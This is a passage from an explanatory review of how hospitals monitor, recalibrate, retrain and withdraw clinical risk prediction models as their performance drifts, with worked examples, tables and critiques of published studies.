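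One solution, *alpha spending*, divides the permitted 5% among the planned looks. Another uses *e-values*, nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 if the model is correct. For the doubling of the odds, a suitable e-value is $2/(1+p)$ for a patient with the event and $1/(1+p)$ for one without it. At a predicted risk of 20%, these are 1.67 and 0.83, which average 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.8 × 0.83 = 1 if the prediction is right.

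The hospital multiplies the e-values as patients arrive. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to limit false alarms. Under this inequality, if the model is correct, the chance that the product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. If the hospital sets the alarm at 20, a correct model therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering it, no matter how often or how long the hospital checks. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) recommends the method over alpha spending when the data are checked at irregular intervals, but not as a replacement for every classical test.

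The logarithm of each e-value is the patient's CUSUM score. Unlike the running CUSUM total, the logarithm of the product has no floor, so years of good performance delay a later alarm. After 10,000 patients in the invented hospital with a correct model, this logarithm would be about −26, and the alarm threshold is +3. If the odds then doubled, the alarm would take over 9,000 more patients, compared with roughly 1,500 for the CUSUM chart. The chart reacts faster because it gives up the lifetime guarantee, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* handles late changes by also accumulating evidence from later starting points.

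### What the 2025 proposal adds

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should state in advance what they are testing and how often they accept being wrong. They separate a change in the data from a loss of performance, and propose two tests for the latter. Let $M_0$ be performance before deployment and $M_1$ performance now. The first test asks whether the drop exceeds a tolerated amount $\tau$:

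$$H_0: M_0-M_1\le\tau\qquad H_1: M_0-M_1>\tau$$

The second test checks whether $M_1$ has fallen below a fixed minimum. Both tests require someone to decide how much deterioration matters medically, which a test for any change does not. A third test compares where in the patient population correct and incorrect predictions occur. It can detect errors shifting into one group even when the overall error rate stays the same.

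Dolin and colleagues say the first test is particularly useful for demonstrating that performance has held up, but as written it can't do that. Both tests assume that performance is acceptable unless there is strong evidence otherwise, and a small hospital will rarely have enough data to provide it. If the minimum acceptable sensitivity is 75% and the true sensitivity has dropped to 60%, a test at the 5% level with 25 events would detect the drop only 41% of the time. The hospital could reverse the hypotheses and require proof that sensitivity is above 75%, but a model with a true sensitivity of 80% would then pass only 10% of the time. Both versions need more events, and the choice between them determines whether patients or the model's owner are worse off when there are too few.

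The proposal is a position paper and leaves several problems open, including scarce labels. Its main tests compare two fixed periods, so a hospital that repeats them monthly still needs a sequential method. Its case against continual learning, in which a model updates itself with each new batch of data, is convincing because such a model needs frequent labels and its past versions are hard to audit once they no longer exist.

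### Subgroups, late outcomes and new definitions

The overall ratio of observed to expected events can be 1 even when a model makes opposite errors in different groups. If a model predicts 10 events in one group and 90 in everyone else, and 20 and 80 occur, the total is correct but the smaller group has twice the predicted events. With only 10 expected events, that group's ratio can vary by ±62% by chance, so a hospital with 100 events a year would need years of data to detect a moderate error there.

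Monitoring many groups also produces more false alarms. Averaging the groups' e-values is a simple correction, because the average is itself an e-value even when the groups overlap. With ten groups, however, one badly affected group would need an e-value of 200 to bring the average to 20 on its own. Pooling several hospitals' data is the only way to get more events quickly, provided that the model fails in the same way at each. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tracked how the subgroup performance of surgical risk models changed from 2014 to 2023. It monitored and updated the models using data from the whole population, which it describes as current practice.

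Late outcomes delay every alarm by at least the prediction period and can also bias the results. For example, the 30-day outcome of a patient admitted last week is known only if the patient has died, so counting everyone with a known outcome would overstate mortality. The hospital should count only patients admitted at least 30 days ago, including those who died early. Dolin and colleagues suggest using earlier substitutes, such as 30-day readmission in place of 90-day readmission, but caution that the relation between the substitute and the real outcome can drift too.

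Overlapping predictions cause a further problem for sequential tests. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that multiplying e-values is invalid when each forecast looks several periods ahead, and that one correction severely reduces the test's power. The same problem arises when a ward model predicts every hour whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours, because a single deterioration determines the outcome for many predictions. Testing one prediction per patient avoids most of the difficulty but tests a narrower claim about the model's performance.

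Changing how an outcome is defined can make a model appear to fail suddenly. In the hospital encounters that Dutta and colleagues studied, sepsis had a prevalence of 1.2% by one definition and 2.9% by another. If a hospital switched from the first definition to the second, a model perfectly calibrated to the first would have an observed-to-expected ratio of 2.4. Dolin and colleagues leave changes in the meaning of labels to future work. A hospital can separate the effect of the new definition from any change in its patients by applying both definitions to the same patients for a while.

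### When a successful alert looks like a failure

Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of deteriorating without extra treatment. Staff treat them all, treatment halves the risk, and 20 deteriorate instead of 40. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5, so the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two even though its predictions were correct.

The other performance measures also get worse. In the invented hospital with 10,000 patients, an alert set at a risk of 10% flags 200 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. The table shows what happens if the alert leads to treatment that halves the flagged patients' risk.

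| Measure | Nobody acts on alerts | Treatment halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 80 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, flagged patients | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 10% |
| Net benefit | 0.0022 | 0 |

The alert prevented 20 deteriorations, but it is now worthless by the hospital's measure of usefulness, so someone who looked only at these figures might switch it off.

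Recalibrating the model could be just as harmful. Suppose the hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%. If it lowers the predicted risk of the first 100 patients from 40% to the observed 20%, they no longer get treatment, and 40 of them deteriorate the following year. The hospital has mistaken the risk *with* treatment for the risk *without* it. Staff need the risk without treatment to decide whom to treat, and some models explicitly predict it. For example, the sepsis system TREWS estimates the chance of septic shock under standard care alone, according to *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022).

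### Retraining on altered outcomes

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated repeated retraining of a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. They assumed that, by acting on the model's warnings, staff saved 5% of the patients it correctly flagged. After one round of retraining, the AUROC was 0.74 and specificity was 27%, compared with 0.82 and 44% when the warnings had no effect on patients. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the example above.

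Those losses probably overstate the effect of saving patients. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected some patients with low scores, and that 1% of the patients the model had correctly classified as low-risk died as a result. If about a tenth of patients would otherwise die, these added deaths change roughly as many records as the prevented deaths do. They also occur among the patients with the lowest scores, where they lower the AUROC most.

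A successful model can also make the data less useful for training a different one. Vaid and colleagues simulated a kidney-injury model whose warnings prevented some later deaths, then trained a mortality model on the resulting records. When half of the correct warnings were effective, the mortality model's AUPRC fell from 0.23 to 0.16, while its AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. The mortality model's developers might not know that the kidney-injury model had been in use.

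*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studied the opposite case, in which a wrong prediction causes the outcome it predicted. A model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors give only palliative care, and a patient who would otherwise have lived dies. The death enters the records as a correct prediction, and the next version of the model is trained on it.

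They simulated this on 31,269 intensive care stays in Boston with a mortality of about 10%. The first model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. After each of 50 updates, they reset the threshold to keep that rate at 20%, but the data they used for this included the altered outcomes. On test data with unaltered outcomes, the false positive rate of a logistic regression rose with each update while its AUROC stayed stable. The stable AUROC means the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, and only the threshold and the predicted risks were wrong.

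Using only recent data for updates made the feedback loop worse, because it excluded the original, unaltered records that had limited the loop. This conflicts with the usual advice to favour recent data when practice changes. A random forest that was never updated did better than one retrained on altered outcomes but worse than one retrained on clean data. The best remedy tested was to leave every flagged patient out of the new training data, which worked almost as well as removing only the incorrect labels.

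Adam and colleagues rightly call this a worst-case analysis. If doctors followed every prediction, the first round alone would raise mortality from 10% to 28%, which any hospital would notice. In their simulations, false positives rose more slowly when doctors relied less on the model. The loop is more plausible on a small scale, where a few extra deaths among very ill patients would not seem unusual.

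### Harm that looks like good performance

Even if it is never retrained, a model can harm patients while appearing to rank them better than before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinic that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. The clinic uses a model of six-month survival to select patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the clinic withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

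In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones, and all are treated at first. Seventy patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.65. Under the new policy, only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long. This widens the gap between the groups and raises the AUROC to 0.75, so the model appears to have improved even though 20 more patients have died.

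Whether a change in AUROC is good news therefore depends on what happened before the model arrived and how staff use it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple case with two groups of patients, in which everyone or no one previously got the treatment:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
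| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration reveals the problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive. But recalibrating the model to predict 20% would make the harmful policy look justified.

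The paper also proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed outcomes. Either staff treat the same patients as before or the changed treatment has no effect. The proof assumes that nothing else changes. In a real hospital, the untreated risk could rise from 20% to 40% while treatment halves it, and a prediction of 20% would still match the observed rate. Even so, if calibration stays stable in a hospital where staff are supposed to act on alerts, there is reason to ask whether they are acting on them.

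### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to monitor only patients who didn't get the extra treatment. Feng and colleagues show that this is valid if the hospital checks calibration at each level of predicted risk, rather than an overall measure such as the AUROC. One of two conditions must also hold. Either the decision to treat depends only on the prediction and other recorded information included in the analysis, or doctors' unrecorded reasons for treating bias the untreated group's risk by an amount that stays constant over time. For example, if doctors treat the sicker half of patients with a 40% risk, the untreated half may have a risk of 30%. If that later falls to 20%, the hospital can still tell that something has changed, even though 30% understated the risk for the whole group.

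This requires no change to anyone's care, but it leaves the least data on high-risk patients, for whom the model matters most. If staff treat 90 of the 100 flagged patients, only 10 untreated patients remain, with four expected events. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the monitor took much longer to detect a change confined to high-risk patients when nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50% got treatment. Its power dropped by 30% if doctors changed their habits just as the risks changed. In a more encouraging test on real records, the method raised an alarm during the pandemic for an unchanged model of nausea and vomiting after surgery.

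Analysts can instead model the treatment. They can give untreated patients extra weight, so that someone who had a 10% chance of going untreated counts as ten people. Feng and colleagues object that nobody knows these chances exactly, that they shift as doctors come to trust the model, and that a few patients with huge weights can dominate the result. Analysts can also add back the events that treatment presumably prevented. But if 20 of 100 treated patients have the event, their untreated risk could have been 40% and halved by treatment, 30% and cut by a third, or 20% and unaffected. The outcomes of treated patients alone can't show which is right, so an error in the assumed effect makes the model's calibration look better or worse than it is. Nobody loses treatment during the analysis, but patients may later if the assumption was wrong.

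Randomly withholding some alerts gives much better evidence. Suppose the hospital flags 1,000 patients with a 40% risk and silences the alert for 100 of them. If nobody else notices that they are ill, about 40 deteriorate, and the hospital learns the untreated risk to within about 10 percentage points. However, the alert would have prevented 20 of those deteriorations. Withholding alerts only from patients with a 10% risk would lead to 5 preventable deteriorations per 100 patients, but the hospital would learn little about patients at higher risk.

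Randomly withholding alerts for some patients is hard to defend once a hospital has good evidence that the alert works. It is easier to defend when no one knows whether it does, as is the case at many hospitals, and doctors can still treat patients on their own judgement. Adam and colleagues doubt that clinicians would accept a system that randomly treats two similar patients differently. Feng and colleagues mention withholding recommendations as an option only where it is ethical.

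Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised rollout, in which some randomly chosen caregivers get the model and others don't, followed by a comparison of their patients' outcomes. This shows whether using the model helps, regardless of any change in its AUROC or calibration. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is cheaper but can't separate the model's effect from that of other changes in care over the same period.

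A trial that randomises wards needs many more patients than one that randomises individuals, because patients on the same ward resemble one another. With $m$ patients per ward and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, it needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many. For 500 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about six times as many. Some wards also have to wait for the model, which delays any benefit or harm to their patients. Hospitals usually introduce software in stages anyway, so choosing the order at random does little to disadvantage patients. The trial measures the model's benefit only at the time of the rollout, and that benefit can change afterwards.

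All these methods require records of who received an alert and what staff did next. Vaid and colleagues warn that without such records, a model's effect on care may be impossible to measure, and the altered outcomes stay in the hospital's data permanently.

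## What repairs a degraded model?

When a model gets worse, a hospital's options range from correcting one input to switching the model off. *Learning from drops*, a 2026 paper on liquid biopsies for cancer, advises choosing a repair based on the type and size of the deterioration and the amount of new data available. The table lists the repairs from the smallest change to the largest. $L$ is the log-odds of the old model's prediction, and the numbers of events are only a rough guide.

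| Repair | New log-odds | New outcomes needed | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the data feed | Same formula | None | Wrong units, missing or late inputs |
| Correct the intercept | $\alpha+L$ | About 100 to 200 events | Label shift, or a similar change in everyone's risk |
| Correct intercept and slope | $\alpha+\beta L$ | Slightly more | Predictions that are also too extreme or too bunched |
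| Refit the coefficients | $\alpha+\sum_j\beta_jx_j$ | Often several hundred events | Concept shift that changes who is at high risk |
| Add a predictor $z$ | $\alpha+\beta L+\gamma z$ | Similar, with $z$ on record | A cause of risk that the model leaves out |
| Retrain from scratch | Any new model | The most | Several changes at once |
| Withdraw the model | None | None | Harm that no available repair can stop |

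### Fixing the data feed

If an input's units change, as in the creatinine example, converting the values back to the original units restores the model completely as soon as somebody notices the change. Recalibration would compensate only for the average error. If a new assay reads differently from the old one, the laboratory can run the same samples on both to estimate the offset $\psi$ and stretch $\theta$, then give the model $(W-\psi)/\theta$ instead of the new reading $W$. If the new assay also adds random noise, no conversion can remove it.

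Repairs should start with the data feed, because a model refitted to faulty data learns to depend on the fault, and its predictions go wrong again once someone fixes the feed. Guan and colleagues also distinguish drift from single bad inputs, such as an impossible laboratory value, which can produce a confident but wrong prediction. The remedy for bad inputs is to check every input before the model runs.

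### Correcting the intercept

An intercept correction adds one constant to every patient's log-odds and leaves the model's other coefficients unchanged. *A Return-to-Work Prognostic Model for Orthopaedic Trauma Patients (WORRK)* used it to adapt a model that predicts which injured patients will still be off work. Because the share of patients still off work differed between 3, 12 and 24 months, the researchers estimated separate constants for 3 and 12 months.

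The best-fitting constant makes the predicted number of events equal the observed number. In the invented hospital, doubling every predicted risk produced 200 predicted events when 100 occurred. A constant of −0.83 brings the total back to 100 by multiplying every patient's odds by 0.44. A predicted risk of 40% (odds of 0.667) becomes 22.5% (odds of 0.291).

| Patients | Doubled risk | Intercept corrected | Intercept and slope corrected | True risk |
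|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.4% | 0.17% | 0.21% | 0.2% |
| 1,400 | 2% | 0.88% | 0.97% | 1% |
| 400 | 15% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 7.5% |
| 200 | 40% | 22.5% | 20.9% | 20% |

At the 10% threshold, the number of alerts falls from 600 back to 200, and net benefit recovers from 0.0011 to 0.0022. The AUROC is still 0.87.

For a rare outcome, the standard error of the constant is roughly $1/\sqrt{\text{number of events}}$. With 100 events, the 95% confidence interval here runs from about −1.04 to −0.62, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by between 0.35 and 0.54.

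Differences in prevalence between hospitals can require large corrections. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, a childhood inflammation of the blood vessels. The aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou. The researchers corrected only the model's intercept. If the difference were pure label shift, the odds would differ by a factor of 4.4.

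### Correcting the slope as well

The second formula, often called logistic recalibration, also multiplies the old log-odds by a slope $\beta$, as Platt scaling does. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* shows how each repair changes a model that predicts the chance of a live birth over several cycles of IVF. The table gives some of the coefficients.

| | Original | Intercept corrected | Intercept and slope corrected | Refitted |
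|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second cycle instead of first | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| Sperm injected into the egg (ICSI) | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

Logistic recalibration shrinks every coefficient by a quarter, so the ranking of couples by predicted probability stays the same. Refitting nearly removes the effect of sperm injection and reverses the effect of male infertility. Recalibration could not have made these changes, so refitting was necessary if they are real, but it damaged the model if they are due to chance.

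Recalibration also can't recover information that the model no longer receives. The deterioration model that Kopanitsa called System A had a calibration slope of 0.71 after its inputs became less complete. Recalibration could bring the slope back to 1, but the AUROC would stay at 0.78.

### Refitting when outcomes are scarce

*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* compared these repairs on the same new data. The researchers took a score fitted to 2015 survey answers, updated it with data from 250 to 4,000 students in each later survey, and tested it on students from other sampling areas. They repeated this 50 times for each survey. The table shows how often each method, using data from 1,000 students, achieved an intercept within 0.1 of 0 and a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. A typical sample of that size contained 79 to 114 suicide attempts.

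| Method | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | 88% | 80% | 84% | 76% |
| Intercept and slope | 84% | 76% | 72% | 66% |
| Refitting all coefficients | 22% | 54% | 68% | 70% |

With 250 students and only about 19 to 27 attempts, refitting lowered the AUROC by around 0.04. Correcting the intercept gave a better AUROC and Brier score than refitting in all 50 repetitions. With 2,000 students, the intercept correction met the calibration target at least 92% of the time. The old score was already well calibrated in 2021, and updating it on small samples mostly added random error.

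This was a favourable test for the intercept correction because the score's calibration slope had stayed close to 1 and its AUROC had hardly changed. A hospital where a new treatment has changed the effects of some predictors has more to gain from refitting the model.

An older study shows that this gain can grow with time. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, trained a model for kidney injury on 2010 and 2011 patients at a Kansas hospital. For each year from 2012 to 2017, they compared it with a new model trained only on that year's patients. When the new models used a quarter of their year's training data, or roughly 500 patients with kidney injury, the old model was better through 2014 and the new ones were better from 2015. When they used all of it, the new models were better every year.

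A third model did best throughout. To build it, Zhang and colleagues continued training the old model on new data, then used logistic regression to combine its predictions with the new model's. This suggests that a hospital shouldn't discard its old data. The size of the advantage is unclear. With the full training data, the reported average AUROC gains were 0.04 over the new model and 0.02 over the old one, which would mean that the old model beat the new one, contradicting the paper's other results. The test patients also came from the same year as the new training data, whereas in practice a hospital would use a model trained on 2015 patients in 2016, after more drift. Zhang and colleagues measured only AUROC and didn't test recalibration.

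### Letting the data choose the repair

A *closed testing procedure* picks the smallest repair that the new data justify. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* explains it for outcomes with two or more categories. For a yes-or-no outcome and a model with $q$ coefficients besides the intercept, it works as follows:

1. Refit the model and calculate $2(\ln\mathcal{L}_{\text{refitted}}-\ln\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}})$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the likelihood of the new outcomes under each model. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with $q+1$ degrees of freedom. If it isn't significant, keep the old model.
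2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the intercept correction, using $q$ degrees of freedom. If refitting isn't significantly better, correct only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the correction of intercept and slope, using $q-1$ degrees of freedom. Refit only if that is significantly better.

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021), this procedure led to fewer updates than recalibrating or refitting at every opportunity. Its weakness is that it depends on sample size. A small hospital may keep a bad model because it has too little data to show that the model needs updating, while a very large one may refit for a trivial gain.

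Another option is to run the procedure only when a monitor detects miscalibration. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises a six-year test by Davis and colleagues of a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation. One retraining and two recalibrations gave better calibration than leaving the model alone or retraining it every year.

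### Adding predictors

When vaccines made early covid-19 models inaccurate, recalibration could correct the average predicted risk but couldn't separate vaccinated from unvaccinated patients. That requires adding vaccination status as a predictor, but it may be missing from many patients' records.

Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, added laboratory results to a model that predicts hospital admission three hours after arrival in the emergency department. They compared it with a model retrained on the old inputs, using 78,475 visits to one hospital and 100,000 to another. Each model flagged the 20% of patients with the highest risks. The model with laboratory results caught more of the admitted patients overall, but far fewer of those who had no results yet:

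| Admitted patients without laboratory results | Retrained on old inputs | Laboratory results added |
|---|---|---|
| Caught at the first hospital | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Caught at the second hospital | 22.6% | 4.9% |

Patients without test results are usually at lower risk, and the update even improved measured calibration among them. But a list meant to direct doctors' attention does little good if it omits ill patients who haven't been tested. The researchers recovered most or all of the lost detections, with almost no downside, by setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results.

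### Retraining on a schedule

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* tested ten retraining schedules in a five-year simulation at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia, which admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department. "Bed error" is the average gap between predicted and actual daily admissions.

| Retraining | Bed error | AUROC |
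|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.6 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.7 | 0.844 |
| Every three months | 3.7 | 0.842 |
| Yearly | 4.1 | 0.837 |
| Every three years | 5.9 | 0.843 |
| Never | 7.7 | 0.822 |

Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly retraining. By 2024, the model that was never retrained was off by 10.6 beds a day, and its AUROC had fallen from 0.852 to 0.799. However, the bed errors look too small to be errors for single days, because with 187 visits a day and a Brier score of 0.113, chance alone would make even a perfectly calibrated model miss by about 3.7 beds. The researchers may have averaged the errors over each week before taking absolute values, in which case the retraining schedules could still be compared.

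The simulation didn't include recalibration. A monthly intercept correction might have removed much of the bed error, but not the loss of AUROC. Retraining the model once took about five minutes on the hospital's computers, so most of the work of frequent retraining is checking each new version.

Training only on the newest patients can make a model's performance decline faster. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a model trained on a single year and tested at another health system had the largest short-term decline of the methods compared, 11.5% after two years. A method that used earlier years and allowed for further drift slowed the decline.

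### Updating after an alarm in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues simulated daily use of their mortality model from March 2019 to August 2020 and found that updates triggered by their label-free drift detector worked better than updates at fixed intervals. The best settings were 120 days between updates, training data from the previous 60 days, and a drift alarm at p < 0.01 based on 1,000 hospital encounters. The 60-day window left time for outcomes to arrive. Training on all patients worked better than training on only those the model had flagged or predicted correctly. Training for too long caused overfitting and *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses what it had learned from earlier patients.

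During the covid-19 pandemic, the updated model did better than one left unchanged (p = 0.007), but the published AUROC gain of 0.44 is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than chance. A misplaced decimal point would explain the figure, since a gain of 0.044 would be similar to the study's other gains. The paper also doesn't describe a separate period for choosing the settings, so the advantage of triggered updates may be smaller at a hospital that has to choose those settings in advance.

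The team also tested ways to move a model between hospitals. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, though the standard deviations were 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. Community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05, from a model trained only on community hospitals. *Fine-tuning*, which here meant retraining only the network's last layer on local patients, helped when those patients came from the same type of hospital. Fine-tuning on more and more community patients made the model steadily worse at academic hospitals.

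At one hospital, the best approach was to exclude another hospital's data from training. The two hospitals differed most in their share of patients in a diagnostic group made up mainly of people receiving palliative care, for whom the model was least accurate. Adding data can therefore make a model worse if the added patients are too different.

### Do pretrained models age more slowly?

A pretrained health-record model first learns general patterns from millions of records, without being trained to predict a particular outcome. Developers then train a small model on top of it for each outcome they want to predict. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on records from up to 1.8 million patients and concluded, in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, that this helped make predictions more robust to changes in the data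 over time.

Other evidence is mixed. *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (2022) compared BEHRT, a neural network for health records based on language-model design, with established heart-risk scores such as QRISK. BEHRT's AUROC fell more than theirs between patients from 1999–2000 and patients from the following decade, but BEHRT remained the best calibrated. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* (2026) describes simple counts of a patient's past diagnoses, tests and treatments as a strong baseline for newer pretrained models, but it compares only their accuracy, not how their performance changes over time. Hospitals therefore have little reason to expect pretraining to remove the need for recalibration.

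### When to withdraw a model

Withdrawing a model makes sense when its net benefit is below zero and the hospital can't repair it quickly. The clearest example is the Michigan sepsis model early in the pandemic, when alerts rose by 43%, according to *Emerging algorithmic bias*. Nobody could have refitted the model properly then, because few covid-19 patients had known outcomes. If staff rely on the alerts, the hospital also needs a replacement, such as a simple score that nurses calculate from vital signs.

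### How updates go wrong

Updating a model during a temporary change can make its predictions wrong once the change ends. Suppose an outbreak doubles everyone's risk for 60 days, and the hospital then corrects the model's intercept using data from those 60 days. If the outbreak has just ended, the updated model predicts twice as many events as occur, while the old one would have been right again. Jenkins and colleagues describe methods that gradually reduce the weight of older data instead of dropping it all at once. If each month counts 90% as much as the month after it, the model is effectively fitted to about ten months of data. It then reacts less to an outbreak but also adapts more slowly to a lasting change.

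Updates can also make predictions worse for a minority. In a hypothetical example, a model correctly predicts 10 events in women but predicts 90 in men, where only 72 occur. Scaling all the risks down to match the actual total of 82 leaves 8.2 predicted events in women, so the model now underestimates their risk by 18%.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* found a milder version of this in 1.7 million operations on US veterans, 91% of them on men. The pneumonia model's calibration had worsened for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Recalibrating the model four times improved predictions more for men than for women and widened the gap again. In the readmission model, by contrast, updating returned the gap in accuracy between men and women to about its original size. The updates were designed only to improve overall performance, so they included no protection for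 either group.

Frequent updates also make results hard to compare over time. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a patient whose health hasn't changed can get a different risk estimate after an update, and that comparing hospitals requires a common standard. If a heart-surgery score is updated each year to match falling mortality, the ratio of observed to expected deaths stays near 1 and hides the improvement. A hospital can keep a frozen version for such comparisons and use the updated one for patient care. It is also risky to retrain a model on outcomes that its own alerts have changed.

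### Testing the new version

A new version can look better by luck, especially when developers try many. Suppose ten candidate updates have no real effect and chance moves each one's measured gain by about one percentage point. The best of them will appear to gain 1.5 points on average.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often updates that improve the validation score bring no improvement on separate data. Across five collections of datasets, this happened with 12.5% to 25.6% of such updates. The rate was 38% to 64% for validation gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points.

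Sunaryono proposes splitting the labelled data into three parts, choosing an update on two of them and testing it on the third, then repeating this until each part has been the test. The hospital accepts the update only if the lower end of the uncertainty range for the gain exceeds a set minimum. This reduced false improvements to 1.7% or less in every collection. In 12 medical tasks they fell from 20% to none, but those tasks came from only six sources, too few to be sure of the size of the benefit. A strict rule also rejects some real improvements, which may be acceptable if the model still works but less so if it is causing harm.

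Random splits don't test how well an updated model will perform after further drift, so the final test should use patients who arrived after those in the new training data. The hospital can run both versions on these patients and show staff only the old version's scores. It should compare calibration and net benefit at the threshold in use, overall and in each important group, and count the patients who would gain or lose an alert. Another useful check, from Siddappa and colleagues, is the share of patient pairs ranked correctly by the old version that the new version also ranks correctly.

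The comparison is easier if the hospital knows how well the model worked originally. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that developers had assessed calibration in only 32% during development and internal validation. Even after a successful test, the hospital should keep the old version ready, along with its threshold and input rules, so that it can switch back if the new one fails.

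## What do hospitals and regulators do in practice?

Someone has to notice that something has changed before anyone can repair a model. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina et al., 2025) describes how this happened at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation. Clalit uses a model with 48 predictors to estimate each patient's risk of going into hospital within a year. Chronically ill patients with high predicted risks get priority for nurse follow-up.

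In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring software detected a shift in one predictor, the patient's latest lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) result. LDH is an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. Staff investigated and found that Clalit had switched to a new LDH test kit in March 2023.

The delay probably arose partly because the model uses each patient's latest result, however old, so the new kit affected a patient's record only after their next test. The distribution kept changing for 18 months. Comparing only the past week's results with older ones would have revealed the full difference between the kits much sooner, and a message from the laboratory in March would have been quicker still.

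To measure the effect, the researchers ran the model on past data every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the new kit would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points in nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1 percentage point in about 1%. Noori and colleagues warn that even small drifts could cause clinically meaningful errors, but these changes would matter mainly for patients close to the cutoff for follow-up.

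The effect was small because the model gives LDH little weight. In the earlier example of model B, a new assay did far more damage because that model depended heavily on the affected test. An input monitor can raise the same alarm in both cases. Running the model with and without the correction, as was done here, is a good way to distinguish the two cases and doesn't require outcome data.

### How many hospitals check their models?

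The best figures come from a 2024 survey of American hospitals, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. That year, 71% of hospitals had predictive models built into their electronic records. The table covers only those hospitals.

| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | Didn't know |
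|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Only about 3% of hospitals said they did no monitoring after launch. Another 18% didn't know, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. About half of the hospitals responded, and those that take monitoring seriously may have been more willing to answer. The published results also have no separate figure for calibration, which is often the first measure to show a problem.

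The survey doesn't show how thorough the checks are, and interviews suggest that many are basic. For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, including clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers. Nearly all of them knew that models degrade, but none described a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining them. The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic centre said that the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had then started with one check a year. A hospital that checks its models once a year could truthfully report that it monitors them, but it would discover a sudden failure six months late on average.

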